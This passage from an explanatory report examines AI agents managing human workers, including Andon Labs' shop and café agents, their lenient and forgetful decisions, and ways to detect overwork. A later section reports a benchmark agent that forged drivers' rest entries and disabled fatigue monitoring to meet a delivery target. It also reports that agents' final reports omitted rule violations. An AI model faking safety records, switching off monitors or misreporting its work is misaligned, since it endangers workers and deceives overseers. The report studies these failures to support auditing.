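Such an agent's decisions come from a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Someone gives the model a written goal, such as running a shop at a profit, and connects it to software that turns parts of its output into actions, such as emailing a supplier or changing a roster. The result of each action goes back to the model as text, and the model writes the next step.

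A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a few months of running a shop produce far more than that. The agent therefore saves notes and documents and looks them up later. A saved rule has no effect unless the agent looks it up.

| | Solver | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| A worker explains a problem in a message | Cannot use the message until someone turns it into data | Can read the message and change the plan |
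| A rule about rest | Checks every roster against the rule, if someone has entered it | Applies the rule if it finds it and reads it correctly |
| A request for an exception | Refuses if a hard constraint forbids it | May agree |
| The same request on another day | Gives the same answer if the data and settings are the same | May give a different answer |
| The weight of rest against cost | A number that people can read and change | A tendency that people have to measure with tests |

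Even a small error rate matters when an agent makes many decisions. The hospital ward in the earlier example fills 77 shifts a week. Suppose an agent fills them one at a time and applies a ban on quick returns correctly 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of a week without an error is $0.99^{77}$, or about 46%. A solver with the ban as a hard constraint makes no such errors, but it also can't make an exception for a nurse who has a good reason for wanting a short gap between shifts.

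An agent can also use a scheduling program to do the calculations. StaffPro, a research prototype from 2025, combines a language model with scheduling algorithms. Managers describe tasks and objectives in ordinary language, and the agent estimates workers' skills and preferences from written feedback. Its developer demonstrated it on a simulated consulting firm, with no real workers who could get tired or resign.

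### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

The best-known real cases come from Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run small businesses to find out how they fail. It previously worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, where an agent called Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Better tools later improved its revenue, but it remained naive about contracts and impostors.

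Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, opened in April 2026. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and put an agent called Luna in charge, with a budget of $100,000, a company card and a connection to the internet. Luna's task was to set up the shop and run it profitably. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna listed Stripe for payments and Gusto for managing employees among its tools. It also had email, a phone line and access to the shop's security cameras.

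Luna advertised the jobs online and interviewed applicants by phone for five to 15 minutes, sometimes offering work after a single call. The Next Web reports that it did not always disclose that it was an AI unless the applicant asked. Fortune (2026) says that Luna hired two full-time workers, but Pirate Wires counts three employees, including one who has worked part-time from the start. An agent called Mona is in charge of Andon Labs' café in Stockholm. Fortune reports that when the café needed a barista, its lead agent also advertised the job, screened and interviewed applicants, and made offers.

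The workers at the shop are formally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. This makes the experiment safer for them than an ordinary job under an AI manager might be. It also limits what the experiment can show, because an agent could not save money by withholding wages.

Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude, but reports differ about the version. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, and TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, names Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs may have changed the model during the experiment. The shop's record shows how one or two models behaved with a particular set of tools and notes, and newer models may behave differently.

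Human involvement varied by task. *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under the AI agent Luna's name, describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. In one week, these included changes to employees' schedules without prior human approval. But when a checkout tool broke, Luna turned to a group it calls the Board. An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, but the scheduling mistakes are consistent with Luna's account, because a person checking the roster would probably have caught them.

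### The cost of a forgetful manager

Luna failed to schedule anyone for the shop's second day, according to Moneywise. The Next Web reports that Luna lost the roster and then emailed every employee to ask someone to come in. Luna also once scheduled a technician and an Andon Labs employee for early on a Sunday, when the employee was not due to work.

A solver that treated staff cover during opening hours as a hard constraint would have caught in advance that no one was scheduled that day. Luna's mistake instead led to a last-minute request, and anyone who agreed to work lost a day off. This happened because Luna lost track of its own plan, without anyone having to decide that the staff's time was worth less than the shop's wages.

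Staff under Andon Labs' agents have also had to deal with messages at night, forgotten leave requests and purchases charged to them. These burdens are small, but none would appear in a wage report. The agent doesn't sleep, but a message it sends at 02:00 may wake someone who starts work at 07:00. A barista who buys milk for the café and waits to be repaid is in effect lending it money.

Mona's orders gave the baristas more problems to fix. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas eventually displayed its strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the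 "Hall of Shame".

Because Mona is an agent, the baristas could explain the problem in a sentence and get a response, which they could not have done with an ordinary ordering program. But they had to know that the eggs might explode, and they had to keep checking a manager that lacked this knowledge. If Mona records only what it bought and sold, it leaves out the time the baristas spend on this.

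Staff can also lack the authority to fix problems, so they have to face customers they can't help. Two visitors to Andon Market wanted to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The employee could not take their money because nobody had authorized it. The visitors spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email, and the mugs arrived broken.

Yet a worker at the shop told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest they had ever had and that the manager was almost a "non-entity". The other workers may disagree, but this account fits what Andon Labs found when it reviewed several months of its agents' decisions.

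### Managers that say yes

TechFeed reports that Luna and Mona approved all 26 requests for time off and gave no warnings for 27 cases of unexcused lateness. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a commentary presented as an AI agent's view, adds that seven of the requests came with less than 48 hours' notice and left the shop closed. The agents also paid above market rates and raised their offers when applicants negotiated.

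Luna treated its staff generously, although its only stated target was profit. The argument about incomplete proxies might suggest that such a target would lead it to squeeze them, but that argument concerns a machine that pushes its objective as high as possible. A language model given a written goal does not necessarily do that, because its developers have trained it to be helpful to the people it talks to, including an employee who asks for Friday off. According to LobsterBlog, the shop had $61,186 left after five months, although rent, stock and furnishing would have used up much of the money under any manager.

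At Andon Market, the employer bore the consequences of the agent's leniency. A hospital ward can't close for a day as a shop can, so if a lenient agent gives one of the ward's four day nurses Friday off and finds no replacement, the other three look after eight patients each instead of six. The agent's messages include thanks from the nurse who asked, but the colleagues who take on the extra work were not part of the conversation. An agent that decides each request as it arrives, without looking at the whole roster, will tend to favor people who ask often and early.

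### The employee who asked to work all of May

One employee wanted to save for a car and asked to work every day in May. Luna approved it.

Luna could have offered the employee a compromise between approving the whole request and refusing it. In May 2026, working every day would have meant 31 shifts, and working only weekdays would have meant 21. Working six days a week would have meant 26 or 27, so the employee could have kept at least half of the ten extra shifts and still had a weekly day off. An agent that can discuss a request in ordinary language is well suited to finding such a compromise.

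LobsterBlog says the approval violated California labor law, while TechFeed says only that it may have done so and that extra pay may have been due. California's day-of-rest rule applies to employers who cause someone to work more than six days in seven. An employee who knows about the right to a rest day and freely gives it up may be allowed to work the seventh day. If so, the approval's legality depends mainly on whether Luna explained the right first and whether the offer was free of pressure. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Luna pressed the employee to work.

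Knowing whether the schedule was legal would not show whether it was sensible. Working four or five hours a day in a quiet gift shop for 31 days is less tiring than working ten-hour shifts for 31 days, and reports of the case do not say how long the shifts were. To account for fatigue, the planner would have needed information about shift length and any second job.

Luna later said that it had been "optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one". The remark is apt, but it is not a reliable explanation of the decision, because a language model shown a record of an earlier mistake can write a plausible reason for it whether or not that reason influenced what it did.

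Andon Labs put the request to AI models again in 21 replays. The models refused it in about two-thirds of the runs, mostly because of overwork, so they could recognize the problem. In about a third of the runs, they would have approved it, as Luna did, and let someone work a month without a break.

A refusal rate of two-thirds also protects a determined employee less than it seems to. Suppose the agent refuses each request with a probability of two-thirds and has forgotten the previous one. After three attempts, the chance that it has said yes at least once is

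$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 \approx 70\%$$

A human manager might also give in on the third attempt, but would usually remember the first two. With 21 runs, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 83%. Runs of the same model may also resemble each other, which would make the result even less certain.

### How Luna came to dismiss someone

In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs reported that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) presented the case as an early look at what it is like to work for an AI boss. The case is also the clearest example of an agent failing to apply its own rule.

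Luna wrote a handbook six days before hiring the employee. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. TechFeed reports that Luna formally recorded six of the 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. The employee had also bought snacks with the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

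Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026) describes the handbook as having "disappeared" from Luna's working memory. Luna found the document when Andon Labs asked it to search, but at first proposed only a warning. A researcher pointed out that there had already been several formal conversations and a written warning. Luna then went through the whole history and recommended dismissal, with a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

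How far this was Luna's decision is debatable. LobsterBlog says the manager made clear that they wanted the worker dismissed, whereas The Next Web describes a more neutral question about whether the worker was still a good fit. Accounts of earlier discipline also differ. The Next Web says Luna gave progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months, but Andon Labs had earlier counted no warnings for lateness. The two accounts may cover different periods. In every version, Luna started the process only after a person prompted it.

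Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. The agent was lenient because it forgot a rule, not out of kindness. An employee who hears "no worries" after each late arrival has reason to believe that lateness is acceptable. If the agent then finds the handbook and counts all 17 late arrivals, the employee loses the job under a rule that nobody had been applying. A manager who enforced the rule from the start would have been stricter and more predictable.

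### What happened when other models faced the same decisions

Andon Labs replayed the dismissal with seven models, three times each. Four models recommended dismissal every time. More capable models tended to recommend it more consistently. GPT-5.6 Terra never did, and Andon Labs gave no reason for the difference. In a separate test, GPT-4o, an older model with a reputation for agreeing too much with users, chose dismissal in 20% of runs.

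Three runs are weak evidence about any single model. A model that recommends dismissal half the time would still recommend it in all three runs one time in eight. The replays also begin after someone has asked for a decision, so they cannot show which models would have detected the lateness unprompted.

The models were even quicker to agree about hiring. TechFeed reports that Luna, looking for a replacement, found an applicant with several warning signs, including many job changes. In all 21 replays, the models recommended hiring this person and treated the job changes as broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded them of the dismissed employee's behavior, the models recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21 replays. Luna could not reach any of the referees, but gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring. The models did the same in 17 of the 21 replays.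 Andon Labs finally required one successful reference check before hiring, and nobody got the job.

The reminder worked, which suggests that the models had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it until someone raised the subject. The same thing happened with the handbook. This weakness is more worrying than ignorance in an agent that plans working hours, because the agent may give an excellent answer when a test asks directly whether a month without a day off is safe, then approve such a month the next day.

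Other models could be more demanding managers. LobsterBlog reports that in scenarios where staff and business interests conflicted, GLM 5.2 sided with employees 63% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74% of the time. These figures don't show which model decided better, since the right answer depends on the scenario. Petersson warns that developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly, so Luna's leniency may be a poor guide to how later agents behave. A firmer agent would handle lateness better but might also stop granting leave.

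### Hiring people for one task

RentAHuman is a website through which AI agents can hire people for single tasks in the physical world. Measuring how often agents manage people there would require counting the tasks that someone completed and got paid for, excluding those in which a human customer made the decisions and the agent only passed them on. The number of people who have signed up is a poor measure of how much work agents give out, because registering takes a few minutes and shows only that someone would like to earn money.

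If 1,000 people register for work and agents commission 20 one-person tasks in a week, at least 980 people earn nothing that week. The agents can choose from many workers without paying them to be available, just as a delivery platform benefits from couriers who wait unpaid.

An agent that hires for one task also has less information than Luna. Luna could in principle have looked back over 23 shifts. An agent that hires someone to queue for a ticket at 05:00 may have no record that the person finished a night shift an hour earlier, and it has no contact with them after the task. Any harm from tiredness would therefore be missing from the record it uses to evaluate the task.

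### How models weigh a worker's enjoyment

The Andon Labs anecdotes come from two small businesses. A larger experiment isolates a manager's decision about whether to give up some performance to make a person's work more pleasant.

In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people in the United States to play a manager who assigns projects to a human worker or an AI system. For each project, participants saw how accurate the human would be compared with the AI, and how much the human would enjoy the project compared with their usual task, on a scale from −100 to 100. The researchers then gave the same choices to 21 language models, 40 times each.

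They described the choices with a standard statistical model:

$$\Pr(\text{human}) = \sigma\big(\beta_0 + \beta_{\text{acc}}\,(x_h - x_{AI}) + \beta_{\text{enj}}\,\rho\big)$$

Here $x_h$ and $x_{AI}$ are the expected accuracy of the human and the AI, $\rho$ is the human's relative enjoyment, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. The weights $\beta_{\text{acc}}$ and $\beta_{\text{enj}}$ measure how strongly accuracy and enjoyment affect the choice, and $\beta_0$ captures any general preference for one kind of worker. The exchange rate $\beta_{\text{acc}}/\beta_{\text{enj}}$ is the number of enjoyment points that offset one point of accuracy.

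The first 200 participants made their choices without knowing how important the projects were. The other 600 saw each project labeled as low, medium or high stakes.

| Stakes of the project | Exchange rate among people | Enjoyment points that offset a 10-point accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 3.46 | 35 |
| Low | 2.96 | 30 |
| Medium | 4.03 | 40 |
| High | 6.11 | 61 |

People were willing to accept worse results so that a worker could do work the worker liked, but less so when more depended on the outcome. When no stakes were stated, they cared more about sparing a worker an unpleasant project than about giving a worker a pleasant one. About 30 points of dislike were enough to offset a 10-point accuracy gap, compared with about 40 points of extra enjoyment.

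Most models also took enjoyment into account, but they differed widely, even within the same family. When no stakes were stated, 13 of the 21 models had an exchange rate that differed significantly from people's, and eight of them gave enjoyment less weight than people did. Six models gave more weight to adding enjoyment than to preventing dislike, while people did the opposite.

The stakes label affected models much more than people. Of the 21 models, 17 gave enjoyment more weight than people did at low stakes, and 19 gave it less at high stakes. From low to high stakes, the exchange rate between enjoyment and accuracy rose by about 3 points among people and by a median of about 18 among models. In five models, enjoyment never outweighed accuracy at high stakes.

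The ward's objective function penalizes each quick return by 60 points, a number that a manager can see and change. A language model also trades off staff preferences against the work, but nobody has chosen the rate or written it down. An employer may unintentionally change how much those preferences count by switching models, and a manager may do the same by adding a sentence to the instructions about how important the work is.

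### Why enjoyment is not fatigue

These results apply only partly to fatigue. People can enjoy work that exhausts them, and the employee who wanted to work all of May might have given every shift a high score. Enjoyment also matters mainly to the worker, whereas a tired nurse may give a patient the wrong dose. The experiment offered a choice between a person and an AI that does not tire, but on most wards the alternative to a tired nurse is another nurse.

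Collins and colleagues told the participants that the accuracy figures already included the effort a worker would make, and that each project went to a different worker, so no worker could get more tired from one decision to the next. In a real roster, a fourth night in a row lowers both the worker's comfort and the quality of the work, so the two sides of the exchange rate would no longer be separate.

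Models may therefore discount tiredness most where the stakes are highest, such as in hospitals and on buses, if they treat it as unpleasant for the worker. High stakes should make them more cautious if they treat it as a threat to the result. The refusals in the May replays show that models can object to overwork, but those runs involved a small shop and did not vary the stakes.

The experiment also gave the models a number for enjoyment. Luna had no such number and would have had to ask its staff how they were coping or infer it from their messages. Collins and colleagues note that real managers often don't know in advance how well someone will do a task or how much they will enjoy it, and that it is unclear whether language models would estimate either the way people do. If an employee answers every night message within a minute, an agent with no other sign of how little they sleep could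 think they are keen.

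## Which signals reveal that a plan exceeds human limits

A plan exceeds human limits when people can carry it out only by giving up sleep, breaks or health. Employers cannot tell this from whether the work gets done, since the home-care worker who lost most of a break still started the next visit on time. They have to look for other signals, each of which is incomplete.

The table compares eleven. A near miss is an event that could have hurt someone but did not.

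| Signal | What it can detect | Delay | Blind spot | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtime concentration | Long weeks that fall on the same few people | One pay period | Second jobs; a heavy load that everyone shares | Working off the clock |
| Quick returns | Too little time to sleep | None, if someone checks the roster in advance | Commutes, children, gaps just above the limit | Leaving late finishes out of the record |
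| Completed breaks | Work that does not fit into the shift | Same day | Breaks that colleagues interrupt | Tapping "break" and carrying on |
| Planned against actual task time | Allowances that are too short | Days | Time that people save by rushing | Tapping "finished" early |
| Overrides | Plans that managers find unworkable | Same day | Problems that workers fix themselves | Editing time records instead |
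| Refusals | Requests that people cannot meet | Same day | People who cannot afford to say no | Punishing refusals |
| Swaps | Shifts that clash with sleep or family | Days to weeks | Private arrangements | Making swaps hard to request |
| Near misses | Danger before anyone gets hurt | Days | Events that nobody notices or reports | Rewarding low counts |
| Sick leave | Illness and exhaustion | Weeks to years | People who work while ill | Penalizing frequent absence |
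| Injuries | Physical harm | Days for accidents, months for strain | Small teams, where injuries are rare | Discouraging reports |
| Resignations | Conditions that people will not accept | Months | People who need the job | Leaving temporary staff out of the count |

Quick returns give the earliest warning, but a single one reveals little, so their number matters more. *Protocol for a systematic review and meta-analysis* reports that 23% of European workers had at least one in the past month. In a Finnish study described in *Health-promoting work schedules*, health workers with five or more quick returns in 28 days had a higher risk of short sick leave than those with none. Those with three or fewer had a lower risk, perhaps because some people choose an occasional quick return.

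Missed breaks are a sign that a plan exceeds human limits, and they are also dangerous in themselves. *Safe limits on work hours for the nursing profession* cites research on workers hospitalized with severe injuries, in which even breaks of less than 30 minutes delayed the injury.

Swaps are harder to count. *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems* (2020) finds that hospital staff often settle what is fair through informal practices outside the official procedure. A ward with few recorded swaps may have a good roster, or its staff may be arranging swaps in a group chat without recording them.

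Sick leave is a noisy signal. *Are long nursing shifts on hospital wards associated with sickness absence?* covers 601,282 shifts. Staff missed 6.3% of them through sickness, in episodes averaging 4.7 shifts. At those rates, the ward with 77 nurse-shifts a week would have about one new episode a week, or 12 in twelve weeks. Chance alone could easily make that 9 or 16, so the ward could not detect a 25% rise in a single quarter.

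Sick leave can also be misleading. Emmanuel and colleagues found that nurses were much less likely to go off sick after six or more long or night shifts in a row. Such runs made up only 0.1% of the data, and the researchers suspect that nurses had chosen them. A hospital that judged rosters by sick leave alone might conclude that these runs improve nurses' health.

### A home-care agency where everything looks fine

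In an invented example, a home-care agency has 20 workers who each work five days a week, for a total of 400 working days in four weeks. After week 4, the planner schedules 10% more visits by cutting the time between them.

| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits completed | 3,200 | 3,520 | 3,500 |
| Visits that started on time | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| Working days with a full break | 88% | 61% | 52% |
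| Swap requests | 14 | 29 | 33 |
| Days lost to sickness | 20 | 22 | 34 |

The workers are completing the extra visits by giving up their breaks, a change that begins in the same month as the new plan. A manager who sees only the first two rows will miss this and call the plan a success. Swap requests also double. If 21 of the last 33 requests are attempts to give away the same evening round, the agency can start by examining that round.

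Sickness rises last and is the weakest evidence, because three people with flu could account for the fourteen extra sick days. School holidays could explain some of the swaps, but neither flu nor holidays would explain why breaks fell in week 5 among people who were at work. The agency could restore the old travel time on half of the rounds, chosen at random. If breaks recover only on those rounds, the cut in travel time was the cause.

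### Why one score is not enough

Combining the signals into one score lets a gain in one cancel a loss in another. If each percentage point counts equally, a 10% increase in visits cancels a ten-point drop in completed breaks, so the planner can keep adding visits while workers complete fewer breaks, without lowering the score.

Separate signals are more useful, provided they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three signals detects 60% of overloaded plans and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, and their errors are independent.

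| Rule for raising an alarm | Overloaded plans detected | Sound plans flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One signal alone | 60% | 10% |
| Any of the three | 94% | 27% |
| At least two of the three | 65% | 3% |

An employer who monitors task times, breaks and finishing times could talk to the team when one of them triggers an alarm and change the plan when two do. This rule fails if all three signals come from the same phone log. A worker who taps "finished" on time to avoid questions distorts all of them at once, so three signals are hardly better than one.

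### What happens when a signal becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop working once people have to meet it as a target. Suppose the home-care agency pays managers a bonus when workers complete 95% of their breaks. The easiest way to earn it is to remind everyone to tap the button, whether or not they took a break. The agency can detect false entries by checking each break against other records from the same minutes, such as those showing that the worker's car was moving.

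Injury counts are also easy to suppress. If a depot rewards a team for a month without injuries, a driver with a sore back may keep quiet so that colleagues don't lose the prize. Serious injuries are harder to hide than minor ones, so a change in the ratio between them can suggest that reports are missing. If a warehouse goes from 40 minor and four serious injuries to 15 minor and four serious ones, the drop probably reflects missing reports rather than safer work, though four serious cases are too few to be sure. A rise in near-miss reports can be a good sign if it means that people have started to trust the reporting system.

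Sick leave shows how a penalty can distort a signal. Some hospital trusts in England's National Health Service use the Bradford score, which multiplies a person's total days of absence, $D$, by the square of the number of separate absences, $S$:

$$B = S^2 \times D$$

A nurse who is off for five days in a row scores 5, while one who is off for five separate days scores 125, although an exhausted person may well be absent in this way. Emmanuel and colleagues say the score discourages nurses from taking sick leave even when they need it. In their data, nurses with more recent sickness episodes were less likely to go off sick again, which the researchers think may reflect such policies.

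Refusals are the signal that disappears fastest, because workers say yes once they learn that they lose shifts or a good rating by saying no. The planner's record then shows a willing workforce, so a refusal rate of zero should worry an employer more than a rate of 5%.

Trucking shows that electronic records do not solve the problem. American truck drivers must record their duty hours, usually with an electronic device. Since April 2026, TTNews reports, inspectors who verify that someone has tampered with the device's data take the driver off the road for ten hours. *CVSA Issues New Inspection Guidance on ELD Tampering, False Logs* (Lockridge, 2026) explains that the guidance separates tampering from more traditional logbook violations. The ten-hour order gives a tired driver time to rest, but it penalizes the driver first, even if an impossible delivery time led to the false record. Prosecutors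 can also pursue the company.

### Who should keep the records

Any manager or planner whose results depend on a signal has a reason to change it. A planner should therefore be able to read the signals but not edit them or change their definitions. If it can redefine a full break as 10 minutes instead of 15, it can immediately improve its score.

One workable division of the tasks would be this:

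| Signals | Who records them | Who audits them, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Overtime concentration, quick returns | Payroll, from hours worked rather than hours planned | An auditor outside operations, who compares them with door or vehicle logs |
| Breaks, task times | The worker's device, with a way for the worker to correct errors | Safety representatives, who observe a random sample of shifts |
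| Overrides, refusals, swaps | A log that nobody can edit afterwards | Worker representatives, who ask staff about changes missing from the log |
| Near misses | A confidential service outside the chain of command | Safety specialists, who compare reports with damage to vehicles and equipment |
| Sick leave, injuries | Occupational health staff, who pass on only group totals | An outside auditor, who checks them against insurance claims |
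| Resignations | Human resources | An outside interviewer, who contacts people after they have left |

A small agency cannot afford all of this, but it can have someone other than the scheduler check 20 random shifts a month.

The separation matters even more when the planner is an AI agent with access to the files. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated fleet of 47 trucks delivering vaccines. Bad weather has delayed them, and enforcing the drivers' rest periods would make 38 trucks late. The agent's target is to deliver more than 98% of shipments on time. Its instructions mention that the compliance check only looks for rest entries and does not test whether they are genuine. In the reported run, the agent invented rest entries for every truck and switched off the fatigue monitoring.

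No real driver was at risk, and the researchers had built the loophole on purpose. In an updated version of the benchmark, with 40 scenarios from several industries, the share of runs with serious misconduct varied by model, from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. The fleet scenario still shows why an auditor needs data that the agent cannot edit, such as vehicle positions from a separate system, which would have revealed that the trucks never stopped.

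An agent's own summary is a poor substitute for such a source. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2026) gave 12 models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule, and judged each run from the tool logs and the final state of the system. The agents' closing reports often left out the violation.

On gig platforms, the company usually holds all the data, so workers may need their own records. *Gig2Gether* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a website where workers log income and expenses and share experiences across platforms. Sixteen workers from three platforms used it for a week. They found it useful for planning and were willing to share data to support policies on safety and pay. The test was short and tracked money more than tiredness, but the same design could total a worker's hours across several apps, which no single platform can do. *Supporting Gig Worker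 Needs and Advancing Policy Through Worker-Centered Data-Sharing* (2024) raises questions about who should own and govern such data and how to ensure their accuracy.

### A tool that lets workers describe what suits them

All eleven signals appear after someone has made a plan, and most appear after someone has carried it out. *Participatory Algorithmic Management* (Lee, Nigam and colleagues, 2021) presents a web tool for finding out beforehand what suits each person. Workers use it to model their own well-being, so that a scheduler could later include the model in its objective function.

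Twenty-five American shift workers, mostly in fast food and retail, used the tool during video calls with a researcher. They first ranked their usual tasks and rated them for stress, physical risk and other qualities. Then they chose the features of a schedule that mattered to them, such as total hours or working only on weekdays, and picked the better of two invented schedules about 28 times. A further 34 or so choices asked which of two coworkers should get a shift. From these answers, the tool estimated a weight, $w_k$, for each feature $k$:

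$$\Pr(\text{A over B}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,(a_k - b_k)\Big)$$

Here $a_k$ is 1 if schedule A has feature $k$ and 0 otherwise, $b_k$ is the same for schedule B, and $\sigma$ again turns the sum into a probability. The tool showed workers the estimated weights next to the ones they had stated at the start and let them choose between the two sets.

The workers wanted very different things from a schedule, and almost every feature was the most important one for somebody. They also disagreed about tasks. Of the 18 who worked as cashiers, six liked that task best and five liked it least. The workers agreed more about fairness, mostly favoring reliable and productive coworkers first, then people who needed hours, and finally those with seniority.

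Several workers changed their minds along the way. One valued total hours most at first but ended up ranking them second to last, behind having weekends free, and planned to tell her manager. *Participatory Algorithmic Management for Worker Well-Being*, a working paper on the same study, reports that the three managers interviewed welcomed the idea. All three wrote schedules by hand and kept notes on what people liked.

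The model of fairness correctly predicted 84% of a worker's choices, but the model of schedules predicted only 56%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Even so, 15 of the 25 workers preferred the estimated schedule weights to their own. The researchers note that workers paid more attention to the weights than to the accuracy. Workers can therefore approve of a model that chooses the wrong shifts for them.

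It would also detect overload poorly. Workers rated their favorite tasks as no less risky to their health than their least favorite ones. A scheduler that followed their idea of fairness would reward people who rarely cancel, which could include those who come to work ill.

### When hospital staff planned their own shifts

The closest large-scale test of the idea took place in Finnish hospitals. The software there lets staff enter the shifts they want, much as in the Swedish hospitals, instead of modeling their preferences. *The Time-Varying Effect of Participatory Shift Scheduling on Working Hour Characteristics* (Turunen, Karhula and colleagues, 2022) followed about 16,500 employees from 2015 to 2019, roughly 6,100 of whom started using the software during that time.

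Their schedules became slightly more demanding. In the first full year, the share of weeks longer than 48 hours rose by 0.6 percentage points compared with the other employees. By the third year, weekend work had risen by 4 points. The researchers think that staff packed their hours together to get longer periods off, as some of the Norwegian and Swedish nurses did.

Short sick leave (one to three days) changed little at first, then rose by 0.2 days per person in the second year and 0.8 days in the third, an increase of 22% over 2015. The third-year figure covers only the employees who started in 2017. Averaged over everyone who used the software, the increase was 0.2 days a year, which the researchers call negligible. Their analysis adjusts for long weeks and short rests, so it may leave out some of the sickness that these caused. An earlier study by the group found less sickness absence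 on wards with the software.

Some employees also used a tool that warned them about long shifts, consecutive night shifts and short recovery times. Their average increase in sick leave was smaller and not statistically significant. But using the tool was voluntary, and people who check their schedule for health risks may look after themselves in other ways.

These results show how long an employer may have to watch for harm. A one-year trial would have missed the rise in sick leave.

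AI-supported versions have rarely been tested on real wards. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) cites a system, used with 156 nurses, that reduced scheduling time and errors. In another study it cites, 38% of 21 nurses and supervisors worried about the AI's reliability and the loss of human oversight.

### Wearables and fatigue cameras

Wristbands and bus cameras make errors that matter for scheduling, though they seem to avoid the problem of what people choose or dare to report. A wristband estimates sleep from movement and heart rate, and a camera can check for a driver's drooping eyelids and nodding head.

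The Fitbit in the study that Kim and colleagues cite often recorded lying awake as sleep. If two nurses each spent eight hours in bed, its error rates would give a reading of 7.4 hours for one who slept 7.5 hours and 6.3 hours for one who slept 5.5. The device would shrink the two-hour difference between them to little more than one hour, mostly by overstating the sleep of the nurse who slept less. Newer devices may do better, but an employer should see a test on people who sleep by day before relying on one.

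Cameras that detect sleepiness can raise many false alarms because most drivers are alert most of the time. Suppose drivers are dangerously sleepy on 10 of a depot's 200 daily duties. A camera that detects 80% of the sleepy drivers and gives a false alarm on 10% of the other duties will raise 27 alarms, of which 19 are wrong. If the depot sent home every driver with an alarm, most of the people it sent home would be alert.

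The same camera could still help find a bad plan. If different drivers on one early duty trigger alarms on 18 of 60 days, when the depot's average would predict eight, the duty is worth investigating. It may start too early, or the low sun may cause false alarms. The depot can investigate both possibilities without knowing which drivers triggered the alarms.

That distinction also matters for privacy. Sleep data can reveal an illness, a new baby or a second job. An employer that sees each worker's data may pick the people who cope best with a bad roster instead of fixing it, and wearing the device is hardly voluntary if those who refuse get fewer shifts. It would be safer to leave the raw data with the worker and give the employer only totals for each type of shift. An alarm in the cab can wake a driver without storing anything, but then it does nothing to correct the timetable.

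### Asking workers directly

Asking workers costs less than fitting them with sensors, and their answers can include the reason for a problem. A wristband may record that a nurse slept five hours, but only the nurse can explain that the last bus home leaves before the shift ends.

The main weakness of surveys is that many people do not answer them. *Effects of a work schedule with abated quick returns on insomnia* reports that 49.1% of the health workers in the Norwegian trial responded to the first survey, and 552 of those 1,314 people completed the second, about a fifth of everyone invited. The most tired workers may have been either the least or the most likely to reply.

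Short questions about recent events work better than general ones. "Did you get your full break yesterday?" has a clear answer that an auditor can compare with other records, whereas almost everyone answers yes to "Are you often tired?", as the survey in Zagreb showed. Asking a few randomly chosen workers each week also spreads the effort and gives earlier warning than an annual survey.

Workers can answer a survey honestly only if their answers can't be used against them. Anonymity offers little protection to a night team of four, because the manager can guess who wrote what. Results for small teams should therefore be released only once several weeks of answers can be combined. Someone who does not assign shifts should collect the answers, such as a safety representative, a union or an outside researcher. Workers also need to see that their answers lead to changes, or they will stop replying.

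A team that expects complaints to bring lighter rounds may also report missing more breaks than it did. Comparing its answers with vehicle or device logs limits this exaggeration and helps to expose breaks that were logged but never taken.

An AI agent could ask these questions every day in the worker's own language. But if the agent also decides who works next week, a courier or barista has good reason to reply that everything is fine. The replies should go to someone else, and the agent should receive only the group's results.

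## How to build human limits into the planner

An employer that records overtime, rest and breaks can also make its scheduler respect limits on them. It can set a hard cap, add a penalty that rises with each person's load, leave some slack in the schedule, or protect the worst-off worker first. The ten-worker example, in which a team needs 40 more hours than its normal week provides, shows how these rules differ.

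### Four rules applied to ten workers

Let $x_i$ be person $i$'s overtime in hours. As before, overtime costs $45 an hour, an eleventh worker costs $2,000 a week, and the assumed hidden cost to each person is $2 times the square of their overtime.

A hard cap limits each person's overtime to $H$ hours:

$$x_i \le H$$

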